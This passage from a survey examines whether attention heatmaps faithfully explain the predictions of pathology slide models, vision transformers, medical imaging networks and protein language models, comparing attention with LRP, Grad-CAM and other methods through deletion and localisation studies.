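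Neither of the two 2026 papers removes patches to test the claim. Li and colleagues note that the high weights fell on dense tissue rather than blank background, and infer that obvious artefacts are less likely to drive the predictions. But they had removed the background before the network received the slide, so the heatmap could hardly have highlighted it. They worried most about staining as a confounder, for instance if positive slides tend to be purple and negative ones pink. A heatmap can't rule this out, because it would show a purple patch in the same red whether the network responded to the dye or to the cells.

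Meseguer and colleagues compared the heatmap for one slide with a pathologist's outline of the tumour and found notable overlap. Their network had to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, squamous cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma. The overlap suggests that the network gave weight to relevant tissue, but since both cancers are tumours, it doesn't explain why the network classified the slide as one rather than the other.

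### A red patch can count against the diagnosis

When the final layer is linear, anyone can calculate what each patch contributed. Let $c$ be the layer's weights for the class in question, and leave out its constant term for simplicity. Then

$$y = c \cdot z = \sum_k a_k \,(c \cdot h_k) = \sum_k a_k s_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the class score of patch $k$. The contribution of a patch is its attention weight times its class score, but the heatmap shows only the weight. Suppose a slide has three patches:

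| Patch | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution | Output without this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The contributions add up to 0.55, so the prediction is positive. Patch A is by far the reddest on the heatmap, but it counts against the diagnosis. If we remove it and rescale the other two weights to sum to one, the output rises to 3. Removing patch B turns the prediction negative. Someone reading the heatmap would wrongly conclude that the network made the diagnosis because of patch A.

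As with patient records, attention weights don't show whether evidence counts for or against a diagnosis. In the standard model they also aren't specific to a class, so the map is the same for every possible output. Some later models learn separate attention for each class, but those weights still don't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. A working model can give high attention to evidence against a diagnosis, because tissue that rules a disease out can be very informative. Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond attention* that an attention map for prostate cancer will mark both benign and malignant areas, since both help to establish what the sample is.

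Their remedy is a prediction-attention-weighted map, which combines attention with a prediction for each patch. They train a separate patch classifier on the 16 patches with the highest attention in each slide. If $p_k$ is its prediction for patch $k$, the map shows

$$\text{PAW}_k = p_k \quad \text{for patches with } a_k \ge q ,$$

where $q$ is a threshold, and leaves the other patches blank. With the threshold at the upper quartile, attention selects a quarter of the patches and the prediction supplies their colour. In one tumour sample, this divided a high-attention region into benign tissue on one side and cancer on the other.

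Bonnaffé and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether the cancer would return after surgery. In a sample from a patient whose cancer did return, the patches that predicted recurrence lay mostly in the connective tissue beside the tumour, while those that predicted cancer lay inside it. Nuclei were less dense in the recurrence patches. Selecting patches by attention alone did not reveal this difference. In the abstract, they generalise that regions predictive of a bad outcome tend not to coincide with the tumour, but the paper compares the two kinds of patches within only one sample, and the recurrence model had a test AUROC of only 0.68.

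These maps add the missing sign, but it comes from the patch classifier. A different classifier makes the slide's prediction and may weigh the same tissue differently. Bonnaffé and colleagues did not test whether removing patches changes the slide's prediction as the maps suggest.

### Two methods that use the slide model's own output

The simplest way to get a score from the slide model itself is the "Single" method, which runs the model on one patch at a time, as if the slide contained nothing else. It takes one short run per patch. In the three-patch example, each patch would receive all the attention in its own run, so the scores would be −0.5, 4 and 1. The method ignores context, so a patch gets the same score whatever surrounds it.

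Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output for the whole slide and passes it back through the network. At each layer it divides the amount among the inputs in proportion to what each supplied, so that the total stays the same. For attention pooling, Hense and colleagues used a rule that treats the attention weights as constants. If $R(z_d)$ is the amount that has reached entry $d$ of the average $z$, patch $k$ receives

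$$R_k = \sum_d \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}} \, R(z_d) .$$

With a linear final layer, $R(z_d)$ equals $c_d z_d$ and the formula reduces to $a_k s_k$. LRP therefore returns exactly the contributions in the table, −0.35, 0.80 and 0.10. Because LRP treats the attention weights as constants, it leaves out the effect of a patch with a high score taking attention away from all the others.

Both methods rank patch B first and patch A last. The attention heatmap has patch A at the top.

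### Removing patches from real slides

Hense and colleagues first tried the methods on an artificial task in which they knew the right answer. They assembled sets of images of handwritten digits and labelled a set positive if it contained more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. A network with attention pooling reached an AUROC of 0.97. They then measured how well each method ranked the supporting digits at the top and the opposing digits at the bottom, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network had learned which digits count for and against a positive label, but its attention weights scored only 0.45, close to the 0.42 of random scores. Single scored 0.89 and LRP 0.91.

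Real slides have no such answer, so Hense and colleagues used a deletion test. They removed the highest-ranked patches first and computed the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. The four tasks were finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, distinguishing the two lung cancers, detecting human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck tumours, and detecting TP53 gene mutations in lung tumours. They tested only slides that the model had classified correctly.

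| Task | Model | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases | attention pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Metastases | transformer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Lung cancer type | attention pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Lung cancer type | transformer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV | attention pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| HPV | transformer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
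| TP53 mutation | attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TP53 mutation | transformer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

LRP had the lowest value in every row. Attention came closest to LRP for metastases in the model with attention pooling, and was little better than a random order for HPV. Hense and colleagues concluded that attention was not faithful outside simple tumour detection, but it did somewhat better in their results than this suggests. For TP53, attention was much better than random in both models, and in the transformer it even beat Single.

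A map without positive and negative scores cannot show whether a region counts for or against a prediction. On one slide, the transformer predicted that an HPV-positive tumour was negative. The LRP map showed evidence for infection along the tumour's border, where a pathologist found a higher density of lymphocytes, a known sign of HPV. It showed stronger evidence against infection inside the tumour, which accounts for the error. The attention map did not separate the two areas. Neither did Single, which gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97 even though the output for the whole slide was close to 0.

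### The test across sixty settings

The same group extended the experiment to ten datasets in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026, Medical Image Analysis). Four were for the classification tasks above. Two were for regression tasks in breast cancer, in which the model predicts a number, either the activity of the gene AURKA or a score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a defect in DNA repair that helps doctors decide on certain drugs. The last four concerned survival with breast, kidney, brain and colorectal cancer.

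For each dataset they trained a model with plain attention pooling, a transformer, and a model built on Mamba, a newer architecture that processes the patches as a sequence before pooling them. They paired each architecture with each of two frozen encoders, UNI2 (trained on 350,000 slides) and Virchow2 (trained on 3.1 million), for a total of 60 settings across the ten datasets.

In every setting they compared six explanation methods and a random order. One method was attention maps, which showed the raw pooling weights, except in the transformer, where they came from attention rollout. Three others used gradients: squared gradients, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients, which also appeared in the tests on patient records. The last two were Single and LRP.

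Their deletion test, patch flipping, sorts a slide's patches by score and divides them into 100 groups. It removes one group after another and records the model's output each time, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest. If $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ are the areas under the two curves, the result is

$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{low}} - A_{\text{high}} ,$$

which they call the symmetric relevance gain. For a faithful map, the output stays high while low-scoring patches disappear and falls quickly when high-scoring ones do, so the gain is large. In the three-patch example, removing patches in the order of attention gives outputs of 0.55, 3 and 1 before the slide is empty, and the reverse order gives 0.55, 0.5 and −0.5. Taking the mean of each list as the area, the gain is −1.33. The order that Single and LRP share has a gain of 2.60.

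Across the 60 settings, Single, LRP and integrated gradients were clearly more faithful than attention, the two simpler gradient methods and the random order. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues measured each difference with an effect size based on how consistently one method outperformed another on the same slides, counting values below 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as strong. The differences between the two groups were strong, and those within the better group were at most moderate. When the researchers ranked all seven methods, including the random order, on each slide, the average rank was 1.8 for Single, 2.1 for LRP, 2.8 for integrated gradients, and between 4.4 and 5.9 for attention and the two simpler gradient methods.

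The architecture affected the ranking of explanation methods most. Single was best for attention pooling and Mamba, while LRP was consistently best for transformers, in which patches interact. Single also ranked first in the regression and survival tasks. In classification, Single and LRP were about equal, integrated gradients did worse, and attention was more competitive than in the other tasks. The choice of encoder made little difference.

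The paper describes attention heatmaps as unfaithful "in almost all cases". The two exceptions are models for finding metastases, one with attention pooling and one with Mamba. In both, attention did not differ significantly from integrated gradients, the weakest method of the better group, and it still did worse than Single and LRP. These exceptions fit the 2024 results, in which attention came closest to LRP on the same task.

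Two of the settings illustrate these averages. Doctors use a cutoff of 42 for the HRD score, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained the model to predict the distance from it, so positive evidence supports a score above the cutoff. On an example slide, Single and LRP highlighted the same parts of the tumour as evidence for a high score, and LRP also marked a smaller area as evidence against one. The attention map highlighted similar structures but could not show which raised the score and which lowered it. When a transformer predicted survival with kidney cancer, the attention map marked considerably different structures from those marked by Single and LRP. On many slides in both settings, attention was no more faithful than a random order.

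### How far to trust patch flipping

Deletion tests on text or photographs have a well-known weakness, because a document with missing words or an image with grey squares may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models avoid this problem because they accept any number of patches, so some can be left out. This is an advantage, but it weakens near the end of the test, when few patches remain. They trained their models on sets of 2,048 patches, and on a slide with 10,000 patches the last step before the slide is empty leaves 100. Transformers can behave strangely on very small sets, as with the HPV slide from 2024, where every patch alone scored at least 0.95 although the whole slide scored near 0.

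The last steps may also favour Single, because it ranks each patch by the model's output for that patch alone, and a test that ends with very small sets of patches partly measures the same thing. Single's lead over LRP in some settings is therefore less secure than the lead of both methods over attention, which would have to come from more than a few of the 100 steps.

Integrated gradients should be interpreted more cautiously. With a transformer, they did worse than a random order on two of the four tasks in the 2024 study, scoring 0.99 for both lung cancer type and TP53. Two years later, they were among the better methods. The studies used different encoders and scored the deletion test differently, and either difference could explain the change. Such a large shift in ranking supports the recommendation by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues to compare several methods for each new application.

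The group has an interest in the result because it adapted LRP to slide models, and three of the 2026 paper's contributors founded or work for a company that develops AI for pathology. But other researchers developed Single, the method with the best average rank. A more important limitation is that the comparison omits both prediction-attention-weighted maps and gradient-weighted attention, the method that did well in Fan and colleagues' tests on hospital records. The poor results on slides therefore apply to raw weights and rollout, which most published heatmaps show, but a map that combines attention with other information could still do better.

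### Comparing the maps with measured gene activity

A map that is faithful to the model may still be misleading about the tissue, because the model can be wrong. The models for TP53 had AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.71, so a faithful map of one of them also shows the reasons for its many mistakes. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore compared maps with spatial transcriptomics, a laboratory technique that measures gene activity at many points on a slide.

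One study used breast cancer slides from four patients, cut into regions of at most 10 by 10 patches. A transformer learned to predict the total activity of one gene in a region, without receiving the measurements for individual patches. It was trained on three slides and its heatmaps for the fourth were compared with the measured activity, and this was repeated for each slide. For the gene FASN, the correlations for the methods Single, LRP and integrated gradients were between 0.54 and 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, they ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides and dropped to about 0.15 on the worst. Attention correlated less well for both genes.

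This study is only a proof of concept. It covers four patients and two genes, and the genes were chosen partly because a model could predict them well. It is still the right kind of test, because the measurements don't depend on the model or on anyone's opinion of the map.

A second experiment shows how a heatmap can be faithful to the model without pointing to the disease. For the HPV task, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide and counted the cells of each type in them. In one group of slides, these patches were rich in inflammatory cells inside the tumour, a recognised sign of HPV. In another, the inflammatory cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often arise there, so the model may have learned to recognise the organ as a shortcut, which the map would have correctly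 shown.

### Finding the tumour

For tumour detection, a heatmap can be useful without explaining the prediction. Ilse and colleagues assumed that one positive patch makes the slide positive, which is realistic for this task. Healthy tissue appears on slides with and without cancer, so it does little to distinguish them, and a network that detects tumours well is likely to give tumour patches the most weight. The same can't be assumed for survival and HRD scores, because evidence for higher and lower predictions may be spread over the whole slide.

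The claim that a heatmap's red area is tumour is about location, so researchers can check it against annotations or special stains without knowing how the network works. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can precede cancer, Bouzid and colleagues (2024, cited by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues) laid attention heatmaps over stained slides to confirm that the high weights fell on goblet cells, the known sign of the condition. A pathologist can also inspect the highlighted tissue directly, though how well people use the maps is a separate question.

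Attention heatmaps only sometimes show what drives the diagnosis. A map scaled to each slide will have red patches even when the slide contains no tumour. A greater concern is that the model may give little attention to small tumours. *Differentiable Zooming for Multiple Instance Learning on Whole-Slide Images* (2022) compares attention maps with a pathologist's annotations on four lymph-node slides with metastases. On two of them, the model gave high attention to metastases of different sizes and classified the slides correctly. It gave little attention to the extremely small metastases on the other two.

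This model discards patches with low attention before it makes its prediction, and it missed both cancers because the metastases received low attention. Its attention maps therefore give a fair account of the error. However, they failed to show where the tumour was, because on slides with tiny metastases the higher weights lay around the edge of the tissue.

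## Do attention maps show what a vision transformer uses in an image?

A slide model usually encodes each patch separately, but a vision transformer lets the patches of an image exchange information in every layer. The map that researchers publish most often shows how much weight the classification token, or summary token, gives to each patch in the last layer.

### The picture that DINO made familiar

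*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) made this picture popular with DINO, a method for training a vision transformer on photographs without labels. DINO uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives only large crops of a photograph, while the student also receives small ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's parameters follow a moving average of the student's. The student's output for a small crop of a dog's ear should therefore match the teacher's output for a view of the whole dog.

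After this training, the summary token's attention in the last layer outlined objects, and different heads highlighted different objects or parts. Some of the figures look very sharp because the network cut each image into 3,600 small patches, compared with 196 in a typical medical model.

Caron and colleagues measured how closely the outlines matched the objects in a standard set of photographs. They kept the most-attended patches that together held 60% of the attention, then divided the area these patches shared with the true object by the total area covered by either. On a scale from 0 to 100, DINO's best head scored 45.9, compared with 27.3 for the best head of the same architecture trained with labels and 22.0 for a random baseline.

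How well an attention map outlines an object depends on the training method, the layer and the head. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared the best head in each layer of several vision transformers. The later layers outlined objects much worse in networks trained with labels or captions than in self-supervised networks, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Three other self-supervised methods produced outlines about as good as DINO's.

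### Why an outline doesn't explain a classification

DINO produces its attention map before there is any classification to explain. To test the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Caron and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output. A second classifier, trained on the same output to decide whether a photograph was taken outdoors, would probably depend more on the background, but the attention map would be identical. The map is also the same for every class within a single classifier, as with attention rollout.

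A network can classify images well even when its attention outlines objects poorly. The network trained with labels classified 79.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.0% for DINO, but its last-layer attention outlined objects little better than the random baseline.

A map of the last layer also leaves out most of the network. In a medium-sized vision transformer, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, it omits 132 of the 144 attention matrices. By the last layer, the patches' vectors have also changed a great deal. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with DINOv2, the successor to DINO. They trained a classifier to name each image's content from only the final vector of one ordinary patch, chosen at random. It was right for 65.8% of ImageNet photographs, which belong to 1,000 classes. A random patch 14 pixels wide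 seldom shows enough to identify an object, so its vector must contain information from the rest of the image.

Some later papers treat the maps as explanations anyway. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) credits attention maps with insights into "the decision-making processes of these models" and discusses DINO and the work by Darcet and colleagues in support. But Caron and colleagues measured how much DINO's maps overlapped with objects, not whether a decision depended on the highlighted patches, and Darcet and colleagues were studying defects in the maps. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes the weights as the "relative importance" of each patch. *ViTAMINS* (2026) makes the more modest claim that its maps separate foreground from background, which can be tested by comparing the maps with true outlines.

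### Bright spots in the background

DINOv2 performed better than DINO on many tasks, but its attention maps were worse. They contained isolated bright spots, often in uniform background areas. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of patches had final vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These long vectors appeared around the middle layers, after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They belonged to patches that closely resembled their neighbours and so added little information.

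Darcet and colleagues then tested what the long vectors contained. A classifier could identify a patch's position from its vector 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% of the time for patches with long vectors. On a dataset of aircraft, a single long vector was enough to identify the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary vector. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A bright spot in the sky may therefore correctly show where the last layer gets its information without showing that the network used the sky.

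To fix this, they added registers, extra tokens that represent no part of the image and give the network somewhere else to store this information. When they trained models with four registers, the long vectors disappeared and the maps became smoother. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's maps, but parts of the original account did not hold for other models. Some smaller models also had long vectors, and one version of DINOv2 had a bright spot in its attention map without a long vector behind it. Retraining may not be necessary, because the method in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the long vectors by editing the activity of the neurons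 that produce them.

A cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. Suppose the summary token gives 0.8 of its attention to the registers and 0.2 to the patches. The figure shows only the patches, with the remaining 0.2 spread across the full colour scale from blue to red. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that, in the last layer, the two larger of four DINOv2 models attend more to the registers than to the patches.

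To see whether this mattered, they blocked the summary token's attention to the registers in that layer and compared the result with the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same representation of the images. In the larger models the representations differed, and a classifier trained on the normal output did poorly when it received only the patches' contribution. For one image in the largest model, the cosine similarity between that contribution and the layer's full output was −0.0092, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The largest model without registers had a similar problem, because its summary token mostly kept information from earlier layers.

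The result shows only that the last-layer map can't be used to identify which patches a large model used. It doesn't show that large models ignore the patches, because the registers and the summary token must have obtained their information from the image at some point. Most of the medical models tested below are of the smaller sizes, where Lappe and Giese found no such gap. The maps from these medical models may represent the last layer fairly, but the mixing in earlier layers is still a problem.

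Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a summary token in the hidden layers. *SAP-ViT* (2026) takes a similar approach to medical images by classifying directly from the patches' final vectors. This removes the summary token, but information still mixes between patches.

### Maps of medical scans

Developers of medical models still offer attention maps as explanations. *DCMM-Transformer* (2025) proposes a new form of attention and claims "clinically superior interpretability" for it. Its evidence is example maps, which are tightly concentrated in mammograms with cancer and follow the glandular tissue in benign and normal ones. These patterns make the maps plausible, but they don't show what the network used.

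In *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification*, Mbonu, Belonwu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 7,023 MRI scans to recognise three kinds of tumour and healthy brains, and it classified 99.29% of the test scans correctly. They drew heatmaps by attention rollout and described them as showing the regions "driving each prediction", but they didn't test the maps' faithfulness or their overlap with marked tumours. On healthy scans, the attention covered symmetrical structures deep in the brain. They inferred that the network focuses on symmetry, but high weights on both sides don't show that the network compares them. Each prediction also averages the network's outputs for five versions of the scan, including flipped and rotated ones, but the rollout calculation they describe covers only one pass through the network.

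Other developers have switched to a different kind of map. *TinyViT-Batten* (2025), on detecting a childhood brain disease, calls raw attention maps "diffuse" and uses Grad-CAM, a method designed for the older convolutional networks. Grad-CAM starts from the vectors in one chosen layer. If $h_{i,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector at patch $i$, and $y_c$ is the score for class $c$, then

$$w_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{i,d}}, \qquad M_i = \left(\sum_d w_d\, h_{i,d}\right)^{+} .$$

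The first formula averages over all $N$ patches to find how strongly each feature raises the class score. The second gives a patch a high value if it contains the features that raise the score, and sets negative values to zero. The map therefore depends on the class and the chosen layer. In a standard vision transformer, the patch vectors that leave the last layer never reach the classifier, so their gradients are zero and the user has to choose an earlier point. "Grad-CAM" maps in two papers may come from different points in the network.

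### Do the maps mark the disease?

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, tested how well three kinds of map locate disease: last-layer attention, Grad-CAM, and the relevance-based method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2020. They used four datasets, which covered colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone X-rays with fractures or implants. In each dataset, medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images.

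Chung and colleagues trained four versions of a medium-sized vision transformer on each dataset. One started from random numbers, and the other three were first trained on ImageNet: one with labels, one with DINO, and one with MAE, which trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of images. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the experts' box. The table gives the share of hits for attention first, then for the relevance-based method.

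| Earlier training | Polyps | Breast tumours | Oesophagus | Bones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.40 / 0.34 |
| With labels | 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| MAE | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.68 |

Attention had more hits than the relevance-based method in ten of the sixteen settings and fewer in four. It had more hits than Grad-CAM in fourteen. In a second test, Chung and colleagues drew a box around the top 5% of each map and measured its overlap with the experts' box. The relevance-based method was best in all twelve settings with earlier training. They concluded that the value of attention maps depends on the context, and they recommend attention for finding the single most important location and the relevance-based method for other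 purposes.

With 50 images, a difference of 0.04 in hit rate is only two images. The boxes for the oesophagus are large and easy to hit, which may be why the network without pretraining scored 0.98 there despite classifying only 69% of the images correctly. In breast MRI, no method had an average overlap above 0.08.

The polyp results show why a test of location can't establish faithfulness. The network pretrained with labels classified 99.71% of the images correctly, and the one pretrained with MAE classified 99.57% correctly. But the highest attention fell on the polyp in 18 of 50 images for the first network and 48 of 50 for the second. Perhaps the first network used clues outside the polyp, and its map correctly showed this. Or perhaps both networks used the polyp, and only the second network's map showed it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with expert annotations can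 favour the wrong method when a network relies on clues outside the annotated area.

### Removing parts of the image

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, ran an early test of faithfulness on chest X-rays. Their network distinguished COVID-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs with 95.4% accuracy. For 300 images, they removed sets of features and measured how well the scores in a map correlated with the network's output. The average correlation was 0.16 for the relevance-based method, 0.10 for attention rollout and 0.07 for LIME, which approximates the network near one image with a simpler model.

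All three values are low, and the one for rollout is probably inflated. A rollout map doesn't belong to any class, so a negative correlation might mean that it fits a different class. Komorowski and colleagues therefore dropped the minus signs for this method only. If the maps had no relation to the output, and their correlations were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.125, dropping the signs would give a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Those are the figures reported for rollout, so the test can't rule out that the maps were uninformative, though it doesn't prove that they were.

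The same study shows that a map's appearance depends heavily on how the attention weights are processed after the network has run. When Komorowski and colleagues averaged the attention heads, rollout highlighted almost the entire X-ray. When they took the highest weight across heads and discarded the lowest 99% of values, it highlighted only a few areas. Although the second map looks more definite, its faithfulness score was no better (0.10, compared with 0.11 for the first).

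Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, a form of gradient-weighted attention. They used four pretrained models (a standard vision transformer, DeiT, DINO and Swin) to classify blood cells and breast ultrasound images. They ran a deletion test and an insertion test. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank or blurred image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and a faithful map should have a large area under the curve.

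The paper states that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" rollout across all the models, but Grad-CAM did better in ten of the paper's sixteen comparisons, rollout did better in five, and one was a tie. Rollout did better in the deletion test for both the standard transformer and Swin, on both tasks.

Barekatain and Glocker didn't include a random ranking, but their figures allow a rough comparison with one. If the insertion and deletion tests use the same background, adding the most important pixels first produces the same images as removing the least important first, in reverse order. The insertion area minus the deletion area is then the symmetric relevance gain from the slide experiments, which should average zero for a random ranking.

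| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeiT | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| DINO | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Swin | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

By this calculation, gradient attention rollout was hardly better than chance for any model. Grad-CAM worked well with DINO, but with Swin it seems to have ranked the pixels in blood cell images in roughly the wrong order. The backgrounds may have differed between the two tests, so small differences from zero mean little, but the better method clearly depends on the model.

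### Collapsed lungs and chest tubes

The most favourable evidence comes from *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023). A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Wollek and colleagues trained a vision transformer to find it on chest X-rays and compared Grad-CAM with the gradient-weighted attention that Chefer and colleagues proposed in 2021. They measured faithfulness, location and usefulness separately.

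The faithfulness test removed image patches in order of importance and replaced them with patches from an X-ray that the network had classified with complete confidence as showing no pneumothorax. Blacking out the patches instead can make the network's output unpredictable. On the main dataset, when the most important patches were removed first, the area under the confidence curve was 0.04 for gradient-weighted attention and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. When the least important were removed first, it was 0.67 for gradient-weighted attention and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The difference between the two orders, where larger is better, was 0.63 for gradient-weighted attention and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. Gradient-weighted attention also did better on the other two datasets.

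This is the opposite of what Barekatain and Glocker found for DINO and DeiT, although the two attention methods are closely related. The studies used different images and different replacements for the removed areas, and perhaps different layers for Grad-CAM. A good result for a method on one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will be faithful on another.

Gradient-weighted attention had a smaller advantage in location. On the main dataset, about 16% of the area it highlighted was inside the marked pneumothorax, averaged over different cutoffs, compared with 11% for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore do well in a deletion test even when most of the area it highlights is outside the disease.

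Wollek and colleagues asked three radiologists to assess 160 X-rays, first with only the network's prediction and then with a map as well. Gradient-weighted attention raised the share of pneumothoraces they found from 61% to 64%, or three more correct readings out of 135. Grad-CAM brought no improvement. The radiologists rated 47% of the attention-based maps useful and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. This gap came mainly from cases in which the network was wrong, where they rated 41 of 90 attention-based maps useful and 27 of 90 Grad-CAM maps. When the network had correctly found a pneumothorax, the numbers of maps rated useful were almost equal, at 47 and 46 out of 90.

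Some of the maps highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so a network can learn to predict the condition from its treatment. A radiologist who sees only the tube highlighted has good reason to distrust the prediction, and the participants said the maps helped them notice this weakness. These maps were implausible but useful, provided they were faithful. Editing the tube out of the X-ray and running the network again would have tested whether the prediction depended on it.

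These results support gradient-weighted attention, but none of the three medical deletion studies tested the last-layer map that DINO made popular. The closest evidence on that map is the 2020 ImageNet experiment by Chefer and colleagues, in which last-layer attention was less faithful than both rollout and their relevance-based method.

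## Does attention in protein, genome and cell models reveal biology?

In medicine, an attention heatmap usually comes with a prediction about one patient. Molecular biologists often set the prediction aside. They train a network on millions of sequences or cells, look at where its attention goes, and treat the pattern as a finding about the molecules. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is appealing because language software automates something people can already do, whereas protein models might also help explain biological processes that nobody fully understands.

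A finding that attention reveals biology is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence from outside the model. It also matters whether attention reveals anything that a simpler calculation on the same data would miss.

### Positions that touch in a folded protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so two positions far apart along the chain can end up side by side. Vig and colleagues counted two positions as a contact if they were at least six places apart in the chain but within 8 angstroms (just under a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein.

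Protein language models are trained only on sequences, not structures. In the most common form of training, the network predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Contacts help with this task because the two amino acids in a contact tend to evolve together. If a mutation changes one, the protein may keep its shape only if the other changes too. A network that attends to one can therefore predict the other more accurately.

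Vig and colleagues examined five transformers on 5,000 sequences. For each attention head, they took all the weights above 0.3 and calculated what share of them connected two positions in contact:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\,\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij} > 0.3]}{\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij} > 0.3]} .$$

Here $f(i,j)$ is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all pairs in all proteins. Of all pairs, 1.3% are contacts. In the best head of each model, contacts made up 44.5% to 63.2% of the strong weights. The highest value came from ProtBert-BFD, which was trained on 2.1 billion sequences.

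The measure counts only strong weights, so a head can score well while missing most of a protein's contacts. But a rise from 1.3% to 63.2% is far too large to attribute to chance, and the protein structures provide an independent standard.

The same paper reports heads that concentrate on binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. One head in the model TapeBert directed 49% of its strong attention to binding sites, which make up 4.8% of positions. It also directed 64% to positions that cells modify chemically after building the protein, which make up 0.8% of positions. These findings are harder to interpret because this binding-site head could just as well be called a modification head.

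The head might also be responding simply to which amino acid is present. For 16 of the 20 amino acids, TapeBert has a head that gives that amino acid more than a quarter of its attention. Histidine often binds metal ions, so a head that attended to histidine wherever it occurred could beat the background rate for binding sites. Vig and colleagues' comparison with randomly shuffled attention weights can't rule this out. They did find that amino acids with similar properties receive similar attention, with a correlation of 0.73 between the similarity of attention and a standard table of which amino acids can replace each other.

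Vig and colleagues called their analyses "purely associative" and wrote that they did not attempt to explain the models' predictions, citing both Jain and Wallace and the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They also suggested that strong attention between positions that don't touch might reflect other kinds of interaction, which biologists could investigate. That is possible, but only an experiment on those pairs could show whether the attention reflects a real interaction or an error.

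### Choosing the heads

A contact map from attention uses only selected heads. ProtBert-BFD has 480 heads (16 in each of 30 layers), and most contain little information about contacts. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) cites earlier work by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which six of the 480 heads carried most of that information. To find those heads, researchers need some proteins whose structure they already know.

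Rao and colleagues, as Thorstenson describes their 2021 study, let a regression choose. They used ESM-1b, a protein model with 660 heads, and predicted whether positions $i$ and $j$ touch from the weights that all the heads place on that pair:

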